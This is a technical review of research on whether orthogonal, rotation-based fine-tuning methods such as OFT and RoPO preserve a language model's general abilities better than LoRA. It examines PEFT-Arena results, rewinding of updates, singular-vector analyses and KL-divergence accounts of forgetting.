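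Halving the number of rotations hurts performance even more, although the energy stays constant and the magnitudes remain. As with OFT's block sizes, a rotation needs enough freedom to learn the new behavior. None of the altered versions were evaluated on the commonsense test, so pure rotation may learn preferences less well but forget less.

Rotating the other side of W₀ is the only one of these changes that lets the angles between neurons vary. Yang and colleagues take the 2.5-point loss as evidence that keeping the angles fixed helps. This assumes that full RoPO rotates the inputs. If the preprint's formula were correct as written, full RoPO would mix neurons, and its better score would be evidence against preserving their angles.

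Even with the likelier reading, the 2.5-point loss from rotating the other side is weak evidence. The value matrices have a quarter as many outputs as inputs, so an output-side rotation has a quarter as many angles in those matrices. The scores also seem noisy. In the last row of the table, a version with all its rotations in the same direction scored 1.9 points lower on average. Reversing the direction of a Givens rotation only changes the sign of its angle, and training can choose either sign, so if the angles start at zero, this version can reach the same matrices by equivalent steps. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, the 1.9-point gap is chance variation between runs, and it is nearly as large as the 2.5-point loss.

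### Later tests

The 2025 version replaces two of the four Givens matrices with a pair of Householder reflections. The reflections start out identical, so they cancel and training begins from the original model. Unlike the Givens matrices, they can mix coordinates that are far apart. Removing them lowered the MT-Bench score on Mistral from 23.6% to 19.6%, which fits the idea that mixing only neighboring coordinates was too restrictive.

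Yang and colleagues also added Llama-2-13B and several newer variants of DPO. The strongest variants came much closer to RoPO than the earlier baselines had. On Mistral, SamPO, which corrects DPO's bias toward length, scored 22.1% on MT-Bench, and RoPO scored 24.0%. On Llama-2-13B, RoPO led the best alternative by 4.0 points. In the abstract on the publisher's website, Yang and colleagues put the lead at 6.2 to 7.5 points, but the results in the paper support a lead of 1.9 to 4.0 points.

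This revision isn't an independent replication, because the team is largely the same and the Mistral scores for DPO and LoRA are the preprint's, rounded. The 2024 version lists GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the 2025 version lists GPT-4o, so either one description is wrong or different judges graded RoPO and the methods it beat.

No other group appears to have repeated the RoPO experiments. The nearest independent evidence comes from supervised training. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA, DoRA, OFT, HRA and two other LoRA variants, tuning the learning rate for each method and training each model three times. They measured forgetting as the increase in a model's prediction loss on general text. Training on code raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.014 with DoRA, 0.015 with HRA and 0.025 with OFT. OFT caused the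 least forgetting in one of the mathematics settings, but neither OFT nor HRA had a consistent advantage across all the experiments.

Li and colleagues also found that at the largest adapter sizes, all six methods changed the hyperspherical energy by less than 0.01% on average. If LoRA changes the energy just as little during preference training, a rotation that holds the energy exactly constant would prevent almost no change. Full-weight DPO may change the energy more, but an ordinary LoRA adapter might be enough to prevent that.

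## How much general ability each method keeps in the PEFT-Arena benchmark

The most favorable evidence for rotation so far comes from PEFT-Arena, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in May 2026 to measure both what a model learns and what it loses during fine-tuning. OFT usually kept more general ability than LoRA of about the same size, and in its best case it lost a third as much while learning more. Three of the seven authors, Zeju Qiu, Bernhard Schölkopf and Weiyang Liu, helped invent OFT, but PEFT-Arena reports the scores on individual tests, so readers can check its conclusions.

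### What the benchmark measures

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model separately on 50,000 worked solutions to math problems and on 23,000 examples of medical reasoning. The target score is the model's average accuracy on three sets of math problems or eleven sets of medical questions.

The general score is the average score on three tests on other subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, NQ (Natural Questions) tests factual knowledge, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) tests reasoning. Forgetting is the drop in this average after fine-tuning. Qwen scored 46.97% before fine-tuning.

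PEFT-Arena doesn't test safety or dispositions such as honesty, refusal and sycophancy, though Huang and colleagues list safety tests as a possible extension. IFEval comes closest to measuring behavior because it tests whether a model follows instructions about how to answer, and a model can answer correctly without following them.

### OFT's best case

The table shows the change in Qwen's scores, in percentage points. The five adapters have between 17.6 and 21.6 million trained parameters.

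| | Mathematics: target | Mathematics: general | Medicine: target | Medicine: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.33 | −12.75 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | +7.03 | −6.72 | +1.68 | −10.91 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | +5.23 | −3.22 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | +9.23 | −22.19 | −20.20 | −28.92 |

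OFT learned more than LoRA in both subjects and forgot less than half as much. LoRA learned and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) had found for programming and mathematics. DoRA's separate length for each neuron made little difference.

KeepLoRA is an additive method that keeps the update away from the pretrained matrix's strongest singular directions. Training on mathematics with KeepLoRA reduced general ability only slightly more than OFT did, but improved mathematical performance less than half as much. Training on medicine with KeepLoRA did not reduce general ability, but it did not improve medical performance either.

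PiSSA builds LoRA's starting factors from the strongest singular components, so training changes those components directly. After mathematics training, the PiSSA model solved only 0.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while the OFT model solved 75%. A score this low suggests that the training settings were wrong for PiSSA, so its scores are weak evidence of what the method can do.

### Other sizes and the smaller model

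Huang and colleagues trained LoRA and OFT at four sizes each, forming pairs with similar parameter counts. The table shows how many points higher OFT's general score was than LoRA's.

| OFT block size and LoRA rank | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, medicine | Llama, mathematics | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 4 | 0.92 | 8.67 | 5.29 | 9.13 |
| 32 and 8 | 5.15 | 6.34 | 4.16 | 12.51 |
| 64 and 16 | 1.06 | 4.25 | 2.20 | 8.52 |
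| 128 and 32 | −1.23 | 1.38 | −0.94 | 3.57 |

OFT retained more in 14 of the 16 pairs, which is a real pattern even though each score comes from a single training run. But its lead of about five points on Qwen mathematics appears at only one size. At the smallest size, both models scored 42.33% on mathematics, and OFT's general score was less than a point higher. At about 40 million parameters, OFT retained 35.97% and LoRA 34.91%. At the largest size, LoRA retained more (38.21% compared with 36.98%), although OFT scored 2.4 points higher on mathematics.

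The best result, from OFT with blocks of 32 on Qwen mathematics, is probably partly due to chance. Its mathematics and general scores were both higher than those of OFT with blocks of 16, although larger blocks allow more change to the model. Increasing the block size again, to 64, lowered the general score by 8.4 points and the mathematics score by 0.7.

OFT's average lead over LoRA is 6.5 points at the two smaller block sizes and 0.7 at the largest. As in the image experiments, preserving angles can't explain this difference, because every block size preserves them. Smaller blocks restrict the rotation more, which may help protect the model's general ability.

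The results on Llama are less encouraging for every method. After mathematics training, OFT with blocks of 32 raised the mathematics score by 2.80 points and lowered the general score by 12.30. LoRA lowered both scores, by 3.73 and 16.46 points respectively. Full fine-tuning raised the mathematics score by 6.10 points, more than twice as much as OFT, and lowered the general score by only 0.90 points more than OFT did. KeepLoRA kept as much general ability as OFT, but lowered the mathematics score by 12.60 points. After medical training, OFT lowered the general score half as much as LoRA (12.53 points compared with 25.04), but both also lowered the medical score.

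VeRA, an additive method that trains only small scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, lost the least general ability on Llama. With 0.82 million parameters, it gained 1.00 point in mathematics and lost 6.24 points in general ability, half as much as OFT. On Qwen, it gained 4.13 points in mathematics without losing any general ability, but its medical score fell by almost 18 points after medical training. A very small additive update can therefore preserve general ability better than a rotation, though the model learns less of the new task.

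All these changes are calculated from the printed scores, because some of the differences printed for Llama don't match those scores. For example, the paper lists a mathematics gain of 6.27 points for full fine-tuning, which fits the slightly lower starting score in Huang and colleagues' earlier workshop version. The newer paper also gives two general scores for the original Llama model, 53.03% in the main results and 56.76% in the detailed medical results. The gap comes mainly from BBH, where the model scored 49.75% in one case and 59.28% in the other. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore come from how the tests were run.

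### Lost knowledge and lost answer formats

Some of the measured forgetting is probably a change in how the models answer, as in RoPO's commonsense tests. After mathematics training, Llama scored 12% on WinoGrande with rank-8 LoRA and 23% with OFT at the smallest block size. WinoGrande questions have two options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would score about 50% by guessing.

Qwen shows the same problem on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on medicine left it with a score of 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But on the benchmark's questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, the same training raised its score from 53% to 64%. The model can't have lost most of its knowledge and also improved on the harder questions. One possible cause is that it learned to reason at length during training and then reached the token limit on the general tests. Training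 allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, while those tests allowed a context of only 1,024.

NQ seems especially sensitive to such changes. On Qwen mathematics, OFT's NQ score was 18.2%, 24.7%, 2.8% and 7.8% as the blocks grew, and LoRA's was almost as erratic. In OFT's best case, NQ accounts for more than half of its five-point lead. On BBH, the two methods are within one point of each other at every size.

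OFT's advantage was much more consistent on IFEval, where it beat LoRA in all 16 pairs, by 1 to 21 points. The largest difference came from training Llama on medicine, which lowered its score from nearly 80% to 48% with rank-8 LoRA but only to 69% with OFT. The IFEval results are the most relevant to behavioral edits because following instructions is closer to a disposition than recalling facts is, but they don't show that OFT would also preserve honesty or refusal.

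Huang and colleagues ran six more tests on some of the models, covering programming, commonsense, knowledge and school mathematics. OFT's average is 3 to 7 points higher in all seven matched pairs that have scores for both methods. However, these averages include WinoGrande and MMLU, which have the problems described above.

A measure that doesn't depend on the answer format could separate the two kinds of loss. For instance, Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* tracks how much worse a fine-tuned model predicts Wikipedia text. With a similar measure, Li, Lu and Liu found no consistent advantage for OFT. OFT may therefore preserve the way a model responds better than it preserves the model's general knowledge of language, though the two studies also used different training data and settings.

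### Whether LoRA had suitable settings

PEFT-Arena trained every adapter at the same learning rate, 0.0002, with 256 examples per batch. Rotation methods such as OFT usually need a higher rate than LoRA, so the shared rate may have kept OFT's changes small. That can't be the whole explanation, because OFT also learned more.

LoRA may have been further from its best settings. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning. In PEFT-Arena, rank-8 LoRA gained less than half as much in mathematics as full fine-tuning. The dataset may have been too large for rank 8, but even rank 32 gained only 10.07 points, compared with 15.33 for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA sometimes loses more performance with large batches than full fine-tuning does, and that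 a higher rank doesn't help.

Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary LoRA scored 48.1% on GSM8K and a version that scales the update differently scored 53.2%. This five-point difference is as large as OFT's lead over LoRA in mathematics on Qwen. But settings that make LoRA learn more could also make it forget more, so only a search over learning rates for both methods would show how much of OFT's advantage remains.

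Hugging Face, which has no stake in either method, also found a slight advantage for OFT in its image benchmark. On the task of teaching a model to draw a particular toy cat, OFT scored 0.708 on image similarity and LoRA scored 0.697, and OFT used about 10% less memory. This supports OFT as a way to learn a subject, but the benchmark doesn't compare what the two models forgot.

### Smaller differences with reinforcement learning

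The results so far come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Huang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Here the model writes eight answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The table shows the change in general score after 200 steps for rank-8 LoRA and OFT with blocks of 32.

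| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | +1.71 | +1.30 | +1.93 |
| Qwen, medicine | −3.75 | −4.17 | +0.27 |
| Llama, mathematics | −0.83 | −0.86 | −2.99 |
| Llama, medicine | −1.22 | +0.50 | −0.72 |

Most of the forgetting is gone, and OFT no longer has a consistent advantage. It retained more general ability than LoRA on Qwen but less on Llama. Its only large lead was in Qwen medicine and came entirely from NQ, where OFT scored 26.5% and LoRA 11.1%. LoRA was ahead on IFEval, and the two tied on BBH. For Llama medicine, the paper lists a 2.99-point loss for OFT, but this is the same figure it gives for mathematics.

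With reinforcement learning, all three methods also learned about equally well. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning gained 12.27 points, LoRA 11.63 and OFT 12.60. LoRA gained as much here as OFT did with supervised fine-tuning, and LoRA's general score went up. Learning from its own answers may keep a model closer to its earlier behavior, but the learning rate for adapters was also 20 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. In this benchmark, retention depended more on whether the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning than on whether the update was additive or rotational.

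OFT also preserved more of the model's variety in longer runs. Huang and colleagues measured the share of mathematics problems Qwen solved at least once in 64 attempts. Between steps 200 and 500, this share fell from 78.6% to 73.6% with full fine-tuning, from 76.7% to 73.8% with LoRA and from 77.2% to 75.8% with OFT. Over the same steps, OFT's accuracy on a single attempt didn't improve, while LoRA's rose by 2.3 points.

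### What changed inside the models

The earlier image experiments left open whether OFT forgets less because it moves the weights less. A measurement by Huang and colleagues counts against this explanation. They took one matrix in the 18th layer of each fine-tuned model and computed how much the weight change altered its output on general text. The average squared change was 0.78% of the squared output with OFT and 0.12% with LoRA. Taking square roots, OFT changed the output about two and a half times as much as LoRA, yet it forgot less on average (11.2 points compared with 15.7). The measurement covers only one matrix per model, so OFT may have changed others less. Still, it is some of the best evidence that the kind of change matters as well as its size.

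Huang and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on whether fine-tuning preserves the relations among a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same general test questions and recorded the activations in two matrices, X₀ and X₁, with one row per sample. They then shifted each column to have an average of zero.

The Procrustes residual measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as well as possible:

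d = min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖, over all orthogonal matrices R.

It is zero if fine-tuning only rotated the activations, which leaves the distances between samples unchanged. Linear CKA compares the same kind of structure:

CKA = ‖X₀ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₀ᵀX₀‖ ‖X₁ᵀX₁‖).

It equals 1 if the two sets differ by at most a rotation and an overall change of scale, and lower values mean they are less alike.

These measures depend on the distances between samples, which OFT can change even though it preserves the angles between neurons. In the two-neuron layer, the original outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.02 apart. Rotating the weights by 30° reduces this distance to 0.95, a Procrustes residual of 0.07, while adding (0, 0.5) to w₁ reduces it to 0.54, a residual of 0.47. But for the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the rotation has a residual of 0.25 and the addition has none. The inputs determine which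 edit distorts the activations more, so only an experiment can show whether OFT preserves activations in a real model.

It did this better than the other methods tested in these models. The table gives averages for the same matrix in the 18th layer after supervised fine-tuning. MiLoRA is a LoRA variant that starts from the weakest singular components.

| | Procrustes residual | CKA | Forgetting, points |
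|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.81 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 15.97 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.865 | 16.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.31 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.56 |

Across 20 fine-tuned models and eight places in each network, forgetting had a correlation of 0.711 with the Procrustes residual and −0.761 with CKA. These strong correlations don't show that distorted activations cause forgetting, because a training run that goes badly wrong, as PiSSA's apparently did, would produce both distorted activations and poor scores. PiSSA's extreme values also make the correlations stronger than they would be for the other methods alone. Among LoRA, MiLoRA and full fine-tuning, LoRA distorted the activations most but caused the least forgetting.

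The 160 measurements also provide less evidence than 160 independent ones would, because they come from only 20 models and each model's single forgetting score is counted eight times. The activations come from the same three tests that define forgetting. If a model starts answering those questions in a new format, its activations on them will probably change too, regardless of how much ability it has kept. To test for causation, researchers could train two models that differ only in a penalty for distorting the activations and compare them at the same target score. Huang and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics rather than a complete causal theory.

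### Scaling back a finished edit

Fine-tuning often changes a model more than it needs to. Huang and colleagues found that moving a fine-tuned model partway back toward the original, which they call rewinding, can recover general ability without further training.

For LoRA, rewinding multiplies the update by a number α between 0 and 1:

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW.

Doing this to a rotation would break it. Halfway along the straight line between w₁ = (1, 0) and its copy rotated by 30° is the vector (0.933, 0.25), whose length is only 0.966. For OFT, Huang and colleagues instead scale Q, the skew-symmetric matrix that generates the rotation, and compute a new rotation from it:

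R(α) = (I + √α Q)(I − √α Q)⁻¹.

The result is orthogonal for every α. The scaling uses the square root of α because rotation strength is defined as 1 − cos θ, which is approximately proportional to θ² for small angles. In the two-neuron layer, α = 0.25 halves the parameter from 0.268 to 0.134 and reduces the rotation from 30° to 15.3°.

PEFT-Arena also tests scaling each layer separately, because OFT rotated the later layers much more than the early ones. One rule reduces the rotations toward the average strength of the first five layers, and the other reduces them to the strength of the layer that changed least. The table gives Qwen's scores, in percent, for OFT with a block size of 32.

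| | Mathematics: target | Mathematics: general | Medicine: target | Medicine: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.30 | 46.97 | 46.36 | 46.97 |
| Finished OFT model | 46.93 | 44.37 | 48.63 | 42.40 |
| All layers, α = 0.8 | 46.93 | 44.82 | 49.17 | 45.76 |
| All layers, α = 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 | 48.83 | 48.15 |
| Scaled to the first five layers | 47.17 | 46.69 | 50.01 | 47.61 |
| Scaled to the least-changed layer | 47.83 | 46.86 | 49.76 | 47.79 |

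At α = 0.4, the forgetting disappears and the target scores are slightly higher than before rewinding. Choosing the best α on the same tests used to score it makes the result look better than it would on new ones. Both layer rules avoid most of this problem because they need no search, and they work almost as well.

As the fine-tuning update is scaled up from zero to full size, the target score rises first and most of the loss in general ability comes near the end. Stopping training early doesn't have the same effect, because during training general ability tends to fall before the target score improves.

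Rewinding also helps LoRA, but it doesn't close the gap with OFT on Qwen mathematics:

| | LoRA, rank 8: target | LoRA, rank 8: general | OFT, blocks of 32: target | OFT, blocks of 32: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 42.47 | 39.22 | 46.93 | 44.37 |
| Scaled to the first five layers | 43.87 | 39.55 | 47.17 | 46.69 |
| Scaled to the least-changed layer | 44.93 | 43.11 | 47.83 | 46.86 |

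With the better rule, LoRA recovers half of the general ability it lost, and its mathematics score rises by 2.46 points. OFT's lead shrinks from 4.46 to 2.90 points in mathematics and from 5.15 to 3.75 in general ability. Rewound LoRA still scores lower on both than OFT without rewinding. In the workshop version, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for many values of α, and OFT had the better curve in both subjects at two adapter sizes. This makes it less likely that LoRA scored lower only because its update had gone too far. However, the table compares the methods at the adapter size where OFT's lead on Qwen mathematics was largest.

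A further comparison seems to favor rotation but may contain an error. Huang and colleagues moved the OFT model's weights back toward the base model in a straight line, as if the update were additive. The model scored worse than when they scaled Q. But the straight-line scores stay around 44% for both mathematics and general ability from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, even though the weights at 0.9 should be almost those of the finished model, which scored 46.93% on mathematics.

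After the longer reinforcement learning runs, rewinding removed OFT's advantage in retention. At the best α for each method, LoRA's general score rose from 43.26% to 48.05% and OFT's from 46.93% to 48.04%. OFT still solved a larger share of problems at least once in 64 attempts, 78.5% compared with 75.3% for LoRA.

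## Experiments that trace forgetting to other causes

In PEFT-Arena, switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning (RL) reduced forgetting more than switching from LoRA to OFT did. Changes in the angles between neurons may therefore not be the main cause of forgetting. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the singular vectors of the weight matrices, in strong new directions that LoRA adds to those matrices, and in how far a model's answers shift.

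### Putting the old singular vectors back

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game. The model is given four playing cards and has to combine their values into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of out-of-distribution generalization.

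| Accuracy under the new rule, % | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, early in supervised training | 17.52 | 19.67 |
| End of supervised training | 8.97 | 17.09 |
| After RL | 15.38 | 19.66 |

Accuracy under the original rule kept rising while accuracy under the new rule fell. Llama lost half of its best score. Qwen's loss is much less certain, because the percentages fit a test of 234 problems, in which case the decline would be only six problems.

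Jin and colleagues then compared the SVD of the weight matrices before and after training. The singular values had changed by no more than about 0.005. They put the pretrained singular vectors back into the fine-tuned matrices and kept the fine-tuned singular values. Restoring the vectors for the top 20% of singular values, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80% of performance under the new rule. The researchers don't say what this is a percentage of. It is probably the accuracy lost during supervised training, since Qwen still had 87% of its best score before any restoration. If so, Llama would have returned to 15 or 16%.

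They also ran the test in reverse, giving the RL-trained models the singular vectors of the models that had forgotten. Llama's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%.

This paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the researchers' notes to one another. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) released a fuller version a month later, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. In that version, returning the singular values to those of the best early checkpoint had a negligible effect under either rule. Restoring the strongest 768 and weakest 1,024 singular vectors recovered Llama's accuracy under the new rule but barely changed Qwen's. The fuller version says only that forgetting correlates with the rotation of singular vectors.

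It also reports a similar decline on tests closer to behavior. As Qwen-2.5-7B trained on worked mathematics solutions, its safety score fell from 74.5 to 70.1 and its TruthfulQA score from 67.0 to 59.5. RL brought them back to 72.9 and 65.2. However, the singular-vector experiments used only the card game.

### What this means for rotation

These results raise doubts about whether OFT prevents forgetting. A rotation turns W = UΣVᵀ into (RU)ΣVᵀ, so OFT changes only the singular vectors, and Jin and colleagues attribute forgetting to changes in those vectors. OFT is guaranteed to preserve the singular values, but these hardly changed in Jin and colleagues' models.

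But almost any small update mainly changes the singular vectors. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries and only 4,096 singular values. In their comparison of six tuned adapters, Li and colleagues prove that a small update with no preferred direction typically moves the singular values of such a matrix only about 1/64 as far as it moves the weights. In their largest Llama adapters, LoRA moved the singular values 3 to 4% as far as the weights, and restoring the original singular values changed accuracy by less than one point. LoRA also mainly rotates singular vectors, so the card-game result is no reason to prefer LoRA to OFT.

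The restoration test is also less informative than it looks. Because the singular values barely changed, restoring all the singular vectors gives back almost exactly the pretrained matrix, and it would be surprising if that had no effect. It is more interesting that restoring a fifth of the directions was enough.

Large turns of singular vectors can also be nearly harmless. For example, suppose a matrix has 1.01 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns the singular vectors on both sides by 22.5°, because the two singular values are so close that a tiny change is enough to mix their directions. The matrix itself barely changes because the turns on the two sides almost cancel. Undoing the turn on the output side alone would increase the two small entries to about 0.38 in magnitude, and the matrix would do something quite different.

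### Whether OFT's rotation is gentler

The evidence is weak for the best available defense of OFT, which is that it applies one shared rotation, often a small one, to all of a layer's input directions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning moves singular vectors unevenly.

Sharing one rotation is not much of a restriction, because in a square matrix the single orthogonal matrix R = U′Uᵀ can carry any complete set of input directions U to any other set U′. OFT is more limited by leaving the output directions fixed, rotating only within blocks and usually not rotating far.

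Ordinary fine-tuning also seems more orderly than assumed in the reply. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared published base models with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. They found that the singular values had been scaled by a nearly uniform factor and that the left and right singular vectors had rotated in nearly the same way. The angles in Jin and colleagues' first paper, reported as small for the strongest singular vectors and near 90° for the weakest, don't show that the rotation was uneven. Their method always lists the angles from smallest to largest, so the curve would rise for any pair of matrices.

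He and Cao also tested what happens when the input and output directions don't rotate together. In the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, they kept the new input directions but restored the pretrained output directions. The result has almost the same form as an OFT update with a uniform change of scale, so it nearly preserves the pretrained angles between neurons. The model produced nonsense and scored 0% on all four tests. Applying the matching rotation to the output directions brought GSM8K back to 84.5%, compared with 85.1% originally. Part of the collapse may come from the arbitrary signs that the SVD gives its vectors. Even so, preserving angles didn't prevent the collapse, so a defense of OFT has to rely on its rotations being small.

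Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on trained OFT models. They restored the largest singular values and corresponding vectors of each matrix to their pretrained state, then measured prediction loss on Wikipedia text. With the largest Llama adapters, this reduced the loss by 0.034 for OFT and 0.025 for LoRA. OFT training had raised the loss by less than the 0.049 increase from LoRA training, so the edit reversed about 70% or more of OFT's forgetting. It also lowered mathematics accuracy by 19 points for OFT and 27 for LoRA, so on Llama these components also held much of what the models had learned. On Qwen, the edit reduced forgetting with almost no effect on accuracy for either method.

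OFT's rotations are therefore not exempt from the problem, even when OFT forgets less overall. Nobody appears to have repeated the card game with OFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning, which would be a closer test. In the fuller version of their paper, Jin and colleagues try to stop the strongest singular vectors from turning by removing the part of each training step that would affect them. They report that this preserved more accuracy under the new rule.

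### Strong new directions after LoRA training

LoRA may have a problem that rotation avoids. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared singular vectors before and after training. The strongest vectors all closely resembled pretrained ones after full fine-tuning, but some resembled none of them after LoRA.

An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned weight matrix whose cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can exist even though the pretrained singular vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector with equal components along all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

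Intruder dimensions appeared in LLaMA2-7B at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. After mathematics training, they were absent at rank 2,048, where LoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning. Four LoRA variants, including PiSSA and VeRA, also had them.

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix without retraining:

W(λ) = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

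where u and v are the intruder's singular vectors and σ is its singular value. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the intruder. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting, measured as loss on pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In RoBERTa-base trained to recognize duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 removed 33.2% with no loss of accuracy.

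Shrinking a neighboring pretrained direction of similar strength, as a control, increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder directions do harm, because the benefit came from shrinking them in particular. But even in these favorable examples, two thirds of the forgetting remained.

The number of intruders also correlated with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.971 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. The RoBERTa correlation may partly reflect the learning rate, since a higher rate changes the weights more and could increase both intruders and forgetting.

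Avoiding intruders isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the strongest vectors, yet it usually forgot more than LoRA after training on one task. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task, LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning. The lowest ranks, which had accumulated the most intruders, did worst. The single-task comparison also depends on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that when the learning rate is varied, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning always beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

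A rotation can't add a strong new component, because it can't change the singular values. This is an advantage over LoRA, especially for a model that will be edited many times in sequence. But a rotation can still turn an old direction until it resembles none of the pretrained ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues' procedure for counting such intruders would find none in an OFT model, however much the model had forgotten, because it checks only the output-side vectors, which OFT doesn't change. A fair count would have to include the input-side vectors too, and their experiments don't include a rotation method.

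### Predicting forgetting from the model's answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was how far the model's answers had shifted on the new task, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)], summed over answers y and averaged over new-task prompts x.

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the fine-tuned one. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. Suppose the original model gives each of two answers half the time. If fine-tuning changes the split to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

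Most of their evidence comes from a small network that they trained on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how well it still recognized clothing. When shown an even digit, the network could answer with any even digit and be correct, so it could reach perfect accuracy with many different sets of answer probabilities. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained, where 1 means all of it.

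| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model, as above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between answer probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activation change, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

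An intervention supports the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. A network trained on these labels with supervised learning forgot less than one trained with RL. In another test, supervised training on the answers of an RL-trained network gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL, so the answers a network was trained to give mattered more than the training algorithm.

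In language models, the fit was weaker but substantial, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and RL caused less forgetting than supervised training that reached the same score on the new task. They attribute this to RL training on the model's own answers, which already have high probability under the model. On the science questions, training on only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full RL.

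KL divergence is a good candidate explanation for forgetting, but it isn't an established law. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large shift on a new task disrupts old abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation used only six results, so this is weak evidence either way.

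The table shows that several common measures of weight change predict forgetting poorly, at least in a small network. It does not include the angles between neurons, hyperspherical energy or the rotation of singular vectors. It is still unknown whether a geometric measure would predict forgetting better.

### Rotation and LoRA at equal output shift

If KL divergence on the new task determines forgetting, OFT and LoRA models with the same divergence should forget the same amount, regardless of how the angles between their neurons changed. OFT could still be better in practice, but only by learning the task with a smaller shift in the model's answers. If preserving the angles itself protects knowledge, the OFT model should forget less even at equal divergence.

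Nobody appears to have run this comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues compare training objectives rather than rotation and LoRA. Li and colleagues measure how much a model changes on general text, which indicates forgetting, but not how far it shifts on the new task. In PEFT-Arena, OFT and LoRA retained similar amounts of general ability after RL on mathematics with Qwen. That fits the KL account, since RL tends to keep the divergence small, but Huang and colleagues don't report the divergence for either method.

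One could easily train both adapters at many learning rates, save checkpoints, and plot forgetting against KL divergence on held-out prompts from the new task. If the two curves coincide, preserving angles does not reduce forgetting beyond what KL divergence accounts for. One could also penalize KL divergence during training and adjust the penalty until the two models have the same divergence. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that such a penalty can control forgetting over a wide range with LoRA. A strong penalty nearly eliminated forgetting but also prevented most of the learning, while a weak one still allowed a lot of forgetting.

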